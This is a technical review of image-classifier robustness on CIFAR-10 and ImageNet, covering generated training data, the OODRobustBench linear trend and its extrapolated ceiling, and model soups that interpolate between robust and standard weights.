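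Generated images probably do narrow the gap between standard and robust networks that train on the same data with the same simple augmentation. They added just 1.2 points each to the standard network's clean and corruption accuracy. They raised the clean accuracy of Wang and colleagues' adversarially trained WRN-28-10 by nearly 8 points, from 84.6% at its best epoch without generated images to 92.4% with them. The twenty-architecture study found that the corruption gap on CIFAR-10 comes from lower clean accuracy, so restoring clean accuracy should close much of it. Raghunathan and colleagues' explanation predicts this result. None of these studies tests it directly by training two networks of the same architecture on the same generated images, one with adversarial training and one without.

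The gap to networks trained with strong augmentation will be harder to close, because a generator trained on clean photographs produces more clean photographs. Siedel and colleagues measured the corruption accuracy of the WRN-28-4 on CIFAR-100, the 100-class version of the dataset, with and without generated images, style transfer and TrivialAugment, which applies one random transformation to each image. The network scored 48.8% with none of the three, 52.0% with generated images alone, 62.3% with style transfer alone, 65.9% with TrivialAugment alone, and 71.6% with all three.

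Robustness to attacks and to corruptions may also require different kinds of extra images. Applying style transfer to half of the generated CIFAR-10 images raised their FID from 2.5 to 18, which should make them worse for adversarial training, based on Wang and colleagues' results. But the altered images improved corruption robustness more than unaltered ones did, probably because the network could no longer rely on texture. Siedel and colleagues did not use adversarial training, so we don't know whether an adversarially trained network would benefit in the same way.

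Extra real images do not seem to fix the weakness on fog either. In a small test in the RobustBench documentation, with 1,000 fog images at the highest severity, a standard model scored 74.4%. A WRN-28-10 adversarially trained with extra real images, which had 89.7% clean accuracy, scored 31.1%. Two robust networks trained without extra images scored 22.0% and 38.8%.

### Generated images on ImageNet

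On ImageNet, there is much less evidence and the gains have been smaller. Gowal and colleagues trained a ResNet-152 with DDPM images and raised its robust accuracy at 4/255 from 44.4% to 45.3%, without changing its clean accuracy. Huang and colleagues used a newer generator to make 4 million images and started from DINOv3, a family of networks pretrained without labels. The table shows their results in per cent.

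| Network and training | Clean | AutoAttack, ℓ∞ at 4/255 | AutoAttack, ℓ2 at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B, adversarial training | 71.9 | 49.4 | 40.0 |
| With generated images | 74.4 | 54.3 | 43.5 |
| With generated images and feature matching | 76.3 | 56.4 | 47.6 |
| ViT-B/16, adversarial training | 73.8 | 51.6 | 53.3 |
| With generated images | 74.7 | 54.9 | 50.8 |
| With generated images and feature matching | 76.9 | 55.5 | 55.8 |

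Generated images raised robust accuracy by 4.9 points for ConvNeXt-B and 3.3 for ViT-B, and clean accuracy by 2.5 and 0.9 points. For ViT-B, they lowered accuracy by 2.5 points under ℓ2 attacks, which the network had not trained on. Even with feature matching, the robust accuracies are less than a point above those of Singh and colleagues, who used no generated images and reached 56.1% with ConvNeXt-B and 54.7% with ViT-B. The generated images may therefore be partly making up for a weaker training recipe.

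The gain on ImageNet may be smaller because fewer images were generated for each real one. The ImageNet training used 4 million generated images, about three per real image, while Wang and colleagues used 50 million for CIFAR-10, or 1,000 per real image. Matching that ratio on ImageNet would take about 1.3 billion images, as many as AdvXL drew from the web. AdvXL's ViT-g, trained on real images, reached 71.0% robust accuracy on ImageNet, far above any network trained with generated ones.

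Neither ImageNet comparison includes corruption accuracy. The CIFAR-10 results are a poor guide to corruption accuracy on ImageNet, because the robust ConvNeXt-L in ARES-Bench kept a smaller share of its clean accuracy under corruption than the standard version did. If the same holds for networks trained on generated images, they could recover most of their clean accuracy and still be less accurate than standard networks on corrupted images.

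## Adversarial robustness tested on corrupted images

The third meaning of "tradeoff" concerns how much adversarial robustness remains when the image under attack is already noisy, badly lit or out of focus. Li and colleagues built OODRobustBench to measure this, and found that robust networks lost an average of 18 points of robust accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and 27 points on corrupted ImageNet images. A network's robust accuracy on the original test images closely predicts its robust accuracy on corrupted ones. Larger networks and more data raise both numbers but barely change the relation between them.

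### Altering the image, then attacking it

Of the 706 networks in the benchmark, 396 were trained on CIFAR-10 against ℓ∞ attacks at 8/255, 239 on CIFAR-10 against ℓ2 attacks, and 56 on ImageNet against ℓ∞ attacks at 4/255. The other 15 were trained for different kinds of robustness. The team collected 187 of the networks from RobustBench and published papers, and trained the rest on CIFAR-10 using 20 convolutional architectures with several settings for each.

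They attacked the altered images with the type of attack and budget that each network had trained against. These images come from the same equal mix of corruptions and four other test sets that they used to measure accuracy without attacks. For ImageNet, the four sets are ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-V2 (new photographs collected in the same way as the originals) and ObjectNet (objects in unusual positions and settings).

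Each network needs 80 rounds of attacks, one on the original images, 75 on corrupted ones and four on the other test sets. AutoAttack is too slow for this, so the team used MM5, a version of the minimum-margin attack that is about 32 times faster than AutoAttack. MM5 looks for the perturbed image on which the correct class has the smallest lead. On the original images, robust accuracy under the two attacks differed by 0.16 points on average. On altered images, in a comparison of ten networks, MM5 overstated robust accuracy by at most 0.4 points relative to AutoAttack, while a 100-step PGD attack overstated it by 1.5 to 5.6 points.

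A second part of the benchmark tests the networks on uncorrupted images, using six attacks that they did not train against. One is an ℓ∞ attack with a larger budget, and another is an ℓ2 attack. ReColor shifts an image's colours, StAdv moves its pixels slightly, and PPGD and LPA limit the change by a measure of visual similarity instead of a norm. Li and colleagues' overall ranking averages the results of both parts, so it does not measure robustness on corrupted images alone.

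### The line

Across many standard-trained networks, accuracy on a new test set is often close to a linear function of accuracy on the original one. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) documented this pattern for a wide range of networks and test sets. Li and colleagues found the same pattern for robust accuracy. For most alterations, a straight line explains over 90% of the variation between networks. The line for ImageNet is

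$$R_{\text{altered}} \approx 0.49\,R_{\text{original}} - 5.8$$

where both values are robust accuracies in per cent. To predict a new network's result, one needs only its robust accuracy on the original images. The Swin-L from ARES-Bench has 59.8%, so the line gives 0.49 × 59.8 − 5.8, or 23.5%. The measured value is 23.6%.

A network above the line has higher robust accuracy on altered images than others with the same robust accuracy on the original images. Li and colleagues call a network's vertical distance from the line its adversarial effective robustness. A network can improve on altered images by moving up along the line, which only requires higher robust accuracy on the original images, or by rising above it. For accuracy without attacks, *Models Out of Line* (2022) describes networks above the corresponding line as exceedingly rare.

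*Accuracy on the Line* reports no linear trend between clean accuracy and ℓ∞ robustness, because networks with standard training have almost none of it, however accurate they are. This is consistent with the linear trend that Li and colleagues found, which relates robust accuracy on the original test images to robust accuracy on altered ones. They also found no clear relation between clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, and only a weak one on ImageNet. According to the OODRobustBench website, RobustBench had already reported a linear relation, but only for three alterations of CIFAR-10 and 39 networks, all ResNets or WideResNets.

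The line fits well partly because the networks range from very weak to very strong, and across such a range almost any two measures of quality will be correlated. Among the CIFAR-10 networks trained against ℓ2 attacks, the line for Gaussian noise explains 94% of the variation in robust accuracy, but only 45% without the networks the team trained itself, which include most of the weaker ones. For the average over all corruptions, the share falls only from 97% to 95%. The line therefore predicts a network's average result well, but is a poor guide to how the best networks will rank on some individual corruptions.

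The relation also holds for agreement between networks, which can be measured without labels. How often two robust networks give the same answer on attacked original images predicts how often they agree on attacked corrupted images, and a linear fit explains 95% of the variation for impulse noise. Someone with unlabelled noisy photographs could use this to estimate a network's robustness on them.

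### Points lost and shares lost

Li and colleagues conclude that more robust networks lose more robustness on altered images, and that progress on the original test set brings diminishing returns. The table shows this drop for six networks, with robust accuracies in per cent.

| Network | Dataset | Original images | Altered images | Points lost | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-70-16 with generated images | CIFAR-10 | 70.7 | 44.4 | 26.3 | 37% |
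| WRN-34-10, TRADES | CIFAR-10 | 52.6 | 31.6 | 21.0 | 40% |
| ResNet-18, fast single-step training | CIFAR-10 | 43.3 | 25.3 | 18.0 | 42% |
| Swin-L | ImageNet | 59.8 | 23.6 | 36.2 | 61% |
| ViT-B | ImageNet | 45.9 | 18.0 | 27.9 | 61% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 32.0 | 9.2 | 22.8 | 71% |

Stronger networks lose more points of robust accuracy, but a smaller share of it. The team's example compares a loss of 30 points for the best CIFAR-10 network with 18 for the weakest one in their table. Those figures include the six unforeseen attacks, which lower the two networks to 40.1% and 25.0%. Even with these attacks included, both networks lose about the same share, 43% and 42%.

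On ImageNet, a ten-point gain in robust accuracy on the original images comes with a 4.9-point gain on altered ones, whether the network goes from 30% to 40% or from 50% to 60%. The relationship is linear, so "diminishing returns" is also a misleading description of it. Because the line has a negative intercept, the share of robust accuracy that a network keeps on altered images rises from about 31% when its robust accuracy on the originals is 32% to 39% when it is 60%.

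Robust accuracy falls on corrupted images because the network makes more mistakes even without an attack, and because attacks succeed more often on the images it still classifies correctly. Swin-L's accuracy without an attack is 78.9% on the original images and 45.8% on corrupted ones. Attacks overturn about 24% of its correct answers on the original images and 49% on corrupted ones. If they had overturned 24% in both cases, its robust accuracy on corrupted images would be about 35% instead of 23.6%. By this calculation, 25 of the 36 percentage points lost come from ordinary mistakes and 11 from greater vulnerability to attack. For the WRN-70-16 on CIFAR-10, each cause accounts for about 13 points.

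Better corruption accuracy alone may not solve the problem. A network that handled corrupted images as well as Swin-L handles the original ones would recover most of the loss on ImageNet, but a corrupted image probably lies closer to the boundary between two classes, where a small perturbation can change the prediction.

### How firm the 43% ceiling is

Li and colleagues extended each line to a hypothetical network with 100% robust accuracy on the original images. That network would reach only 43% robust accuracy on altered images for ImageNet and 66% for CIFAR-10. They conclude that existing methods are unlikely to achieve high robustness on altered images, no matter how much they improve robustness on the original ones.

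The ImageNet figure combines corruptions with the four other test sets. The line for corruptions alone reaches 48%, and the line for the other sets reaches 38%. The lines for individual corruptions end anywhere from about 92% for brightness to about 8% for fog, with JPEG compression at about 81%, Gaussian noise at about 64%, snow at about 49% and defocus blur at about 29%. A single ceiling therefore does not show that robustness carries over almost completely to some corruptions and nearly disappears on others.

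A bigger problem is the choice of a straight line. The most robust ImageNet network in the benchmark has 59.8% robust accuracy, so everything above that is extrapolation. Li and colleagues fitted raw percentages, while *Accuracy on the Line* transformed its accuracies first to make the relation more linear. One such transformation is the logit, ln(p/(1 − p)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. A line fitted to logits always ends at 100%, so it can't show a ceiling below that.

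Comparing the straight line with a logit line through the benchmark's Swin-L and ResNet-50 shows how much this matters. Both lines pass within about two points of the other ResNets, ConvNeXts and Swins in the benchmark's ImageNet results, but they then diverge.

| Robust accuracy on original images | Straight line | Logit line |
|---|---|---|
| 59.8% (Swin-L) | 24% | 24% |
| 71.0% (level of AdvXL's ViT-g) | 29% | 33% |
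| 90% | 38% | 64% |
| 100% | 43% | 100% |

The ceiling is therefore much less certain than the line. The prediction for existing networks is more reliable. If AdvXL's billion-parameter transformer follows the same trend as smaller networks, an attacker could still fool it on about two thirds of corrupted images.

Another reason the 66% ceiling on CIFAR-10 may be too high is that it assumes ordinary robust accuracy can reach 100%, whereas Bartoldson and colleagues put the limit near 90%. The line's slope is about 0.71, so using their limit would lower the ceiling to about 59%.

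### Size, architecture and data

The next table shows how far several ImageNet networks lie from the line. The two ConvNeXts are the versions with a convolutional stem that Singh and colleagues trained, and the others come from ARES-Bench.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Original images (%) | Altered images (%) | Distance from the line (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 26 | 32.0 | 9.2 | −0.5 |
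| ResNet-152 | 60 | 43.6 | 14.1 | −1.3 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 50 | 52.7 | 19.4 | −0.4 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 198 | 57.8 | 23.1 | +0.8 |
| Swin-B | 88 | 56.3 | 21.5 | −0.1 |
| ViT-B | 87 | 45.9 | 18.0 | +1.5 |

Robust accuracy on altered images rises by 13.9 points from ResNet-50 to ConvNeXt-L, but only 1.3 of those points come from being higher relative to the line. Model size has no consistent effect on that position, since larger ResNets fall further below the line and larger ConvNeXts rise above it.

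Plain vision transformers do somewhat better than the line predicts, and the training recipe also seems to matter. Singh and colleagues' ViT-B without the convolutional stem and Debenedetti and colleagues' largest XCiT both have about 48% robust accuracy on the original images, and the line predicts about 18% for both on altered ones. The ViT-B reaches 20.4% and the XCiT 15.8%. The ViT-B was trained with heavy augmentation and the XCiT with the light recipe, which raised its robust accuracy on the original images. The light recipe may have lowered the XCiT's robust accuracy on corrupted images, although the two architectures also differ.

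On CIFAR-10, extra data mainly move networks along the line relating robust accuracy on original images to robust accuracy on altered ones, and real images have no clear advantage over generated images. Recent improvements in generated images have raised robust accuracy on altered images by less than the line would suggest. Switching from DDPM to EDM images raised the WRN-70-16's robust accuracy by 4.5 points on the original images but by only 1.7 on altered ones.

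Augmentation has a surprisingly small effect. TrivialAugment greatly improved corruption accuracy in Siedel and colleagues' networks, which were trained without adversarial attacks. In adversarial training, it was the only advanced augmentation that improved a network's position relative to the line, by an average of about half a point across a ViT-B and a WideResNet. The others, including AutoAugment and CutMix, raised robust accuracy more on the original images than on altered ones.

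### Methods above the line

The benchmark paper's abstract mentions several promising directions, and its main text names four training methods that might beat the predicted ceiling. Three of them far exceed it only against the unforeseen attacks. The table shows how far each method is from the two predicted lines, in points.

| Method | Robust accuracy, original images (%) | Distance from the line, altered images | Distance from the line, unforeseen attacks |
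|---|---|---|---|
| Hypersphere embedding | 53.8 | −0.7 | +16.2 |
| MMA | 41.9 | 0.0 | +10.7 |
| Adaptive smoothing | 69.5 | −1.0 | +9.4 |
| VR | 49.9 | +1.5 | +6.6 |

Hypersphere embedding rescales the network's features and final weights to a fixed length, MMA gives each training image its own perturbation budget, and adaptive smoothing combines a robust network with a standard one. None of the three keeps more robustness on corrupted images than ordinary adversarial training would at the same level. The gains against unforeseen attacks may also be partly an artefact, because MM5 gave unreliable results for MMA and one other published method, and the team had to use a stronger version of the attack on MMA.

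VR adds a penalty when the network's features differ too much between perturbed versions of the same image. It is the only one of the four that is above the line on altered images, and only slightly. VR has 31.8% robust accuracy on altered images, compared with 31.6% for an ordinary WRN-34-10. On the original images without attacks, VR has 72.7% accuracy and the WRN-34-10 has 86.5%.

Robustness to one kind of attack also poorly predicts robustness to very different ones. Among the CIFAR-10 networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks, ordinary robust accuracy explains 98% of the variation in accuracy under the larger ℓ∞ budget, but only 10% under StAdv and 2% under LPA. Similarly, in the twenty-architecture comparison, accuracy under several norm-bounded attacks did not predict corruption accuracy.

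Methods built for corrupted images also do not protect against attacks on those images, unless they include adversarial training at a substantial budget. Li and colleagues tested two from RobustBench's corruption leaderboard. CARD-Deck, which uses compressed networks, has 83.5% accuracy on altered CIFAR-10 images, 7.5 points more than the best WRN-70-16, but only 0.5% when an attacker perturbs them. PLAT, from Kireev and colleagues, has 80.3% accuracy on altered images and 0.0% under attack. Zou and Liu's *On the Adversarial Robustness of Out-of-distribution Generalization Models* also found that methods for changed data are vulnerable to attacks. Attempts to handle both changed data and attacks have not yet worked well. MSD+REx trains against several attacks and treats each as a separate environment, so that the network learns features that hold across all of them. It has 26.2% robust accuracy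 on altered images, 4 points below a ResNet-18 with ordinary adversarial training.

### A collapse under noise

One method, HAT, falls far below the line. This 2022 form of adversarial training aims to improve clean accuracy by reducing the margin, the distance between a network's training images and its class boundaries. HAT's robust accuracy falls by 46 points under Gaussian noise, 43 under impulse noise and 38 under shot noise, compared with 9, 12 and 8 points for the average network.

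The HAT-trained WRN-28-10 ranks 22nd on the benchmark's CIFAR-10 leaderboard, with 60.9% robust accuracy on the original images, but falls to 57th when the ranking includes altered images and unforeseen attacks. Its robust accuracy on altered images is 35.1%. A WRN-28-10 trained with another method, AWP, has slightly lower robust accuracy on the original images (60.1%) but higher robust accuracy on the altered ones (38.2%).

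The three kinds of noise can account for this whole difference. HAT loses a total of 98 more points on them than the average network does. Dividing by 15 corruptions, and then by two because corruptions are half of the combined score, gives 3.3 points. A near-total failure on noise is therefore easy to mistake for ordinary variation in the combined score.

Li and colleagues do not explain the collapse. Debenedetti and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks and some models trained with AutoAugment show a milder version of it. One possible cause is that a smaller margin is just large enough for the perturbation budget, so noise uses it up before the attack begins. A network can score well on clean images and under AutoAttack and still lose most of its adversarial robustness on noisy images.

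### Web-trained networks

The ImageNet networks in the benchmark's published results were adversarially trained on ImageNet-1K, so we can't tell from them whether large transformers trained on web images would follow the same line. Training data might change it. Zimmerli and colleagues compared four CLIP encoders with the same ViT-L/14 architecture but different training sets. Corruptions at severity 3 turned right answers into wrong ones in 25.8% of cases for the worst encoder and 13.2% for the best. Data quality mattered more than quantity, and scaling up without filtering brought little benefit. These encoders had only standard training and were not attacked on the corrupted images, so the result shows only that data selection can roughly halve the part of the loss caused by corruption.

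Work on making CLIP robust tests attacks on altered images, but mostly on ImageNet-R and sketches rather than corruptions. *AGFT* (2026) compares its adversarial fine-tuning method with earlier ones, including TGA-ZSR, which uses the encoder's attention maps. TGA-ZSR does better on ImageNet, the dataset used for fine-tuning, but AGFT has the highest clean and robust accuracy on both altered sets. The two methods therefore cannot both lie on the same line with a positive slope. A reversal between two close competitors is compatible with a strong overall trend, but it means that choosing a method by ImageNet results alone can lead to the wrong choice for altered images.

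*R-TPT* (2025) leaves CLIP's weights unchanged and adjusts the text prompt for each test image. With a ResNet-50 encoder, this raises accuracy under attack on ImageNet from 0.1% to 47.7%, and R-TPT also does best under attack on four altered versions of ImageNet. The result is hard to compare with the OODRobustBench line because that benchmark, like RobustBench, excludes defences that optimise at test time. Such defences can stop a standard attack and still fail against one designed for them, and researchers have not agreed on how to test them.

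## Interpolating the weights of robust and standard models

A standard network and a robust network with the same architecture can be combined by averaging their weights. Averaging two arbitrary networks gives a useless result, but with suitable networks, varying the proportions gives a range of classifiers from robust to standard without further training. In *Seasoning Model Soups for Robustness to Adversarial and Natural Distribution Shifts*, Croce, Rebuffi and colleagues (2023) mixed four versions of a ViT-B/16 into a network with 69.3% accuracy on ImageNet-C, compared with 64.5% for a standard ViT-B/16. But the best mixtures for corruptions consisted mainly of the version fine-tuned on clean images, and the paper doesn't report their accuracy under attack. The result is therefore better evidence of a gain on corruptions than of a network with both kinds of robustness.

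### Why the networks need a common start

*Optimizing Mode Connectivity via Neuron Alignment* (2020) explains one obstacle to averaging weights. Reordering a layer's hidden units, along with their weights, does not change what the network computes, so two networks that learned the same function separately will usually have their units in different orders.

A tiny network shows how averaging weights can fail. It has one input, $x$, and two hidden units, each of which leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The incoming weights are 1 and −1, and so are the outgoing weights. For $x=3$, the first unit gives 3 and the second gives 0, so the output is 3. For $x=-3$, the first unit gives 0 and the second gives 3, which its outgoing weight turns into −3. The network therefore returns its input. A second network with the same two units in the opposite order does the same.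 But averaging the two networks' weights makes every weight zero, so the averaged network always outputs zero.

Rebuffi and colleagues interpolated between the weights of two ViT-B/16 networks trained independently on ImageNet, one with standard training and one with adversarial training. Moving 10% of the way from the adversarially trained network to the standard one cut clean accuracy from 76.9% to 28.7% and robust accuracy from 56.2% to 8.6%. At the midpoint, clean accuracy was 0.14%, about chance level for 1,000 classes.

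*Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) describes two usual ways around this. The networks can share the early part of their training, or an algorithm can reorder the units of one to match the other. Reordering may not be enough for a robust and a standard network, because Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness*, found a barrier of high loss under attack on the path between them.

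Model soups rely on a shared start. A soup is one network whose weights are a weighted sum of the weights of several fine-tuned networks:

$$\theta=\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\theta_i,\qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i=1$$

Here $\theta_i$ is all the weights of network $i$, and $w_i$ is that network's share. *Robust Zero-Shot Generalization for Open-Vocabulary Action Recognition via Task Arithmetic* (2026) describes the original form, in which the networks start from the same pretrained weights and learn the same task with different training settings.

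A linear approximation helps explain why this can work. Suppose fine-tuning moves each network only a short distance $\tau_i$ from the common start $\theta_0$, so that $\theta_i=\theta_0+\tau_i$. Over short distances, the network's output $f$ changes almost in proportion to the change in its weights. Because the shares add up to one,

$$f\Big(x,\ \theta_0+\sum_i w_i\tau_i\Big)\;\approx\; f(x,\theta_0)+\sum_i w_i\,\nabla_\theta f(x,\theta_0)\cdot\tau_i\;\approx\;\sum_i w_i\,f(x,\theta_i)$$

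The soup then behaves roughly like an ensemble, which runs every network and averages their outputs, but it needs only one pass.

Shares can also be negative, which is called extrapolation. With shares of 1.2 and −0.2, the soup lies a fifth of the distance between the two networks past the first, in the direction away from the second.

### Four versions of one robust transformer

Unlike earlier work on model soups, Croce and colleagues mix networks trained for different goals. They started with a ViT-B/16 adversarially trained on ImageNet for 300 epochs against ℓ∞ attacks at 4/255. They then fine-tuned copies of it against ℓ2 attacks with a budget of 4, against ℓ1 attacks with a budget of 255, or on clean images only. About one epoch was enough to give a copy a new kind of robustness. Short fine-tuning didn't work well for making a standard network robust, which fits the difficulties Ngnawe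 and colleagues had when fine-tuning non-robust networks.

For the corruption experiments, the team used a copy fine-tuned on clean images for 100 epochs to get slightly higher clean accuracy. This gave it much more time than the other ingredients to move away from the robust weights it started from.

Along the path from the robust starting model to its briefly fine-tuned standard copy, clean accuracy rises from about 77% to 81%, while accuracy under ℓ∞ attack falls from a little under 60% to around 10%. These figures are approximate because they are read from a chart. On average, robust accuracy falls by about a dozen points for each point of clean accuracy gained. The change is smooth, so a user can choose a compromise by setting a single number.

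Mixing the weights of networks trained for similar goals can produce a network that outperforms them all. On CIFAR-10, a mixture had the highest accuracy under ℓ2 attacks, beating even the network trained specifically against them. On ImageNet, the best mixture of an ℓ∞-robust network and its ℓ2 copy gave the ℓ∞-robust network a coefficient above 1, but this extrapolation improved ℓ∞ accuracy by less than half a percentage point on 5,000 images. When the goals were further apart, mixing did worse than joint training. On CIFAR-10, the best mixture classified 42.0% of images correctly under all three kinds of attack, while a network trained on all three at once reached 47.2%.

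### Accuracy on ImageNet-C

The team then looked for soups that do well on eight test sets: ImageNet itself, a relabelled version of it, ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, sketches, ImageNet-C, and "conflict stimuli", which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. They tried 460 combinations of the four ingredients, with shares between −0.4 and 1.4 in steps of 0.2. They chose one soup for each test set, and one with the best average over all eight. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

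| Network | Passes per image | Clean | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞-robust ingredient | 1 | 76.88 | 55.44 |
| Standard ViT-B/16, trained independently | 1 | 82.64 | 64.45 |
| Four ingredients run as an ensemble | 4 | 81.31 | 68.17 |
| Single soup for all eight test sets | 1 | 82.49 | 66.82 |
| Soup chosen for ImageNet-C | 1 | – | 69.34 |
| Co-training with the pyramid attack | 1 | 83.14 | 67.01 |
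| Co-training with AdvProp | 1 | 83.39 | 70.39 |

The soup chosen for ImageNet-C is 13.9 points more accurate on corrupted images than the ℓ∞-robust ingredient and 4.9 points more accurate than the standard network. AdvProp scores a point higher than this soup without mixing any weights. The single soup has almost the same clean accuracy as the standard network and is 2.4 points more accurate on corrupted images.

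The paper shows the other three ingredients' ImageNet-C accuracy only in a chart, measured on the 1,000 images used for selection, where the top five soups beat each of them. This leaves a gap in the evidence, because the copy fine-tuned on clean images for 100 epochs is the natural baseline. It started from adversarially trained weights, so it may handle corruptions better on its own than a standard network trained from scratch, and some of the soup's 4.9-point lead could come from it.

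The chosen shares support the same conclusion. In the best soups for ImageNet-C, the standard copy has a share of 0.8 or 1, so the shares of the three robust networks sum to 0.2 or 0. When they sum to 0, a positive share for one robust network cancels a negative share for another, and the soup is the standard copy plus a small multiple of the difference between those two networks' weights.

The best mixture also varies with the corruption. For pixelation and JPEG compression, the standard copy's share shrinks as severity increases, and a robust network takes over (the ℓ1 copy for pixelation, the ℓ∞ network for JPEG compression). This agrees with the ARES-Bench finding that robust models' disadvantage is smallest at high severity. Using a separate soup for each corruption and severity might raise the overall score, but the user would need to know the type and severity of corruption in each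 picture.

The single soup also did better on ImageNet-C when its robust copies were trained against weaker attacks. Halving the usual attack budgets raised its accuracy from 66.8% to 69.1%, with clean accuracy almost unchanged, while a quarter of the usual budgets gave 67.4%. The soup chosen specifically for ImageNet-C hardly changed, at 69.4% and 69.5%.

### What the 1,000 labelled images contribute

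The team chose the soup for ImageNet-C by searching on 1,000 random labelled images with the same corruptions as the test, covering every type and severity. Choosing three free numbers is a much weaker use of the test corruptions than training on them, which the creators of ImageNet-C discouraged, but it still relies on information that was not used for the standard network.

Overfitting to the 1,000 images is a small concern, because the search tunes only a few numbers and the selection images make up about 2% of the full test set used for the scores in the table. In a separate test on ImageNet, ImageNet-A, sketches and conflict stimuli, 100 images were enough to find a good soup reliably, but that test didn't include ImageNet-C.

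More importantly, each per-set score belongs to a different network. The 69.34% comes from a soup chosen for its accuracy on corrupted images, and the 82.29% comes from another soup, chosen for its accuracy on clean images. The paper therefore gives neither the clean accuracy nor the robust accuracy of the soup that does best on ImageNet-C. Croce and colleagues put the average of the per-set scores in brackets because no single network achieves it.

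Picking a soup specifically for ImageNet-C added 2.5 points to the single soup's 66.8%. But the runner-up for the single soup had nearly the same average over the eight test sets (59.48%, compared with 59.46%) and scored 68.75% on ImageNet-C, only 0.6 points below the specialised soup. The benefit of selecting a soup specifically for corruptions is therefore small to moderate. The single soup's ImageNet-C score also benefited somewhat from selection, since ImageNet-C was one of the eight sets used to choose it.

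On conflict stimuli, the single soup scores 38.5%, while the soup selected for this set scores 67.0%, which is 7.6 points above the ℓ∞-robust ingredient. All of the best soups for this set give the standard copy a share of −0.4, the lowest value in the search. Croce and colleagues suggest that subtracting the standard weights reduces the reliance on texture that is typical of standard networks. The 67.0% was measured on the same images used to select the soup, since the search used all 1,280 images in the set.

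*Barycentric Anchored Weight Search for Robust Model Merging* (2026) searches for mixtures of ordinary fine-tuned networks. Its accuracy on ImageNet was 79.5%, but only 71.3% when the search used images from ImageNet-R to choose the mixture. A gain on one kind of altered image can therefore come with a loss on the original images, and readers cannot check whether this happened with the ImageNet-C soup.

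### Two tokens in one transformer

Rebuffi and colleagues avoided the problem of a common starting point by sharing nearly all the weights throughout training. A ViT processes a learned vector, the classification token, alongside the vectors that represent the image patches. Their co-trained network has 86 million parameters and uses two of these tokens, one for clean images and one for attacked images, each with 768 numbers. Its final layer averages just the patch vectors, so the token affects the prediction only through attention.

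The network has 83.8% clean accuracy with the clean token when co-training puts a weight of 0.4 on the clean loss. With the adversarial token, it has 78.3% clean accuracy and 52.2% robust accuracy under 40 steps of PGD. The clean token $\phi_{\text{clean}}$ and the adversarial token $\phi_{\text{adv}}$ can also be mixed, as $\beta\,\phi_{\text{clean}}+(1-\beta)\,\phi_{\text{adv}}$. The next table gives accuracy in per cent for several mixtures and for an ensemble that runs the network once with each token and averages the two predictions.

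| Share of clean token (β) | Clean, mixed token | ImageNet-C, mixed token | Clean, ensemble | ImageNet-C, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.25 | 56.67 | 78.25 | 56.67 |
| 0.3 | 79.74 | 59.73 | 82.15 | 68.57 |
| 0.5 | 81.49 | 64.74 | 83.24 | 69.79 |
| 0.7 | 83.05 | 69.27 | 83.62 | 70.04 |
| 0.9 | 83.69 | 70.07 | 83.73 | 69.99 |
| 1 | 83.76 | 69.92 | 83.76 | 69.92 |

Replacing the adversarial token with the clean one raises corruption accuracy by 13.3 points and clean accuracy by 5.5. The network's accuracy on corrupted images is 72% of its clean accuracy with the adversarial token and 83% with the clean token, so lower clean accuracy explains less than half of the gap in corruption accuracy. Both tokens are used in a single network, with the same architecture, training images and augmentation, and switching between them changes fewer than one weight in 100,000.

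The mixture that does best on corruptions has a β of 0.9, but it beats the clean token by only 0.15 points. Its 5.6-point lead over the standard ViT-B/16 therefore comes almost entirely from co-training.

The ensemble columns show that the linear approximation is rough when the tokens being mixed are far apart. At β = 0.5, the ensemble is 5 points better on corrupted images than the mixed token. The two tokens have a cosine similarity of only 0.14, so a mixture halfway between them is unlike either. The ensemble also gives a better compromise between clean and robust accuracy, but takes twice as much computation.

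Extrapolation again improves accuracy very little. A β of 1.05 raises clean accuracy from 83.76% to 83.81%, and a β of −0.05 raises robust accuracy from 52.19% to 52.26%. On ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, these gains amount to 25 and 35 images.

### A frontier with small exceptions

In these experiments, the soups that do best on ImageNet-C use mostly standard weights, usually with a small contribution from the robust weights. That contribution makes them slightly more accurate on corruptions than the standard model alone. Otherwise, moving toward the robust weights increases adversarial robustness but lowers corruption accuracy.

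Rebuffi and colleagues plot clean accuracy against robust accuracy for their mixtures, but their corruption table doesn't include robust accuracy. At a β of 0.9 it is probably close to zero, as it was for a similar network using the clean token alone. The soup that Croce and colleagues chose for ImageNet-C probably also has little robustness, because its main ingredient had 100 epochs of training without attacks. Running AutoAttack on that soup would show whether it does.

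Zhu's method, RiFT, slightly improves accuracy on corrupted images without reducing adversarial robustness. It fine-tunes only the layer that matters least for robustness, using clean images, and then interpolates between the old and new weights. Among the interpolated models whose robust accuracy is no more than 0.1 points below the original, it keeps the one with the highest clean accuracy.

For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, RiFT raised accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 73.6% to 75.7%, and robust accuracy stayed at 53.6%. Fine-tuning every layer gave a similar corruption accuracy (75.5%) but lowered robust accuracy by a point. Averaged over three architectures, corruption accuracy rose by 1.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.8 on both CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, a 200-class subset of ImageNet with small images. Clean accuracy rose by similar amounts, so most of the gain on corruptions probably comes from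 better clean accuracy. The robustness test was a ten-step PGD attack, which could miss a small drop in robustness.

Mixing weights during training gives a larger gain on both counts. *Generalist++* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025) trains one copy of a network on clean images and another on attacked ones, and keeps a running average of their weights. Late in training, both copies restart from this average every few epochs, which stops them from drifting too far apart. The table gives results in per cent for this method and ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10.

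| Network and training | Clean | AutoAttack at 8/255 | CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, adversarial training | 84.32 | 44.37 | 75.20 |
| ResNet-18, Generalist | 89.09 | 46.07 | 77.67 |
| WRN-32-10, adversarial training | 87.32 | 46.11 | 74.83 |
| WRN-32-10, Generalist | 91.03 | 52.91 | 79.25 |

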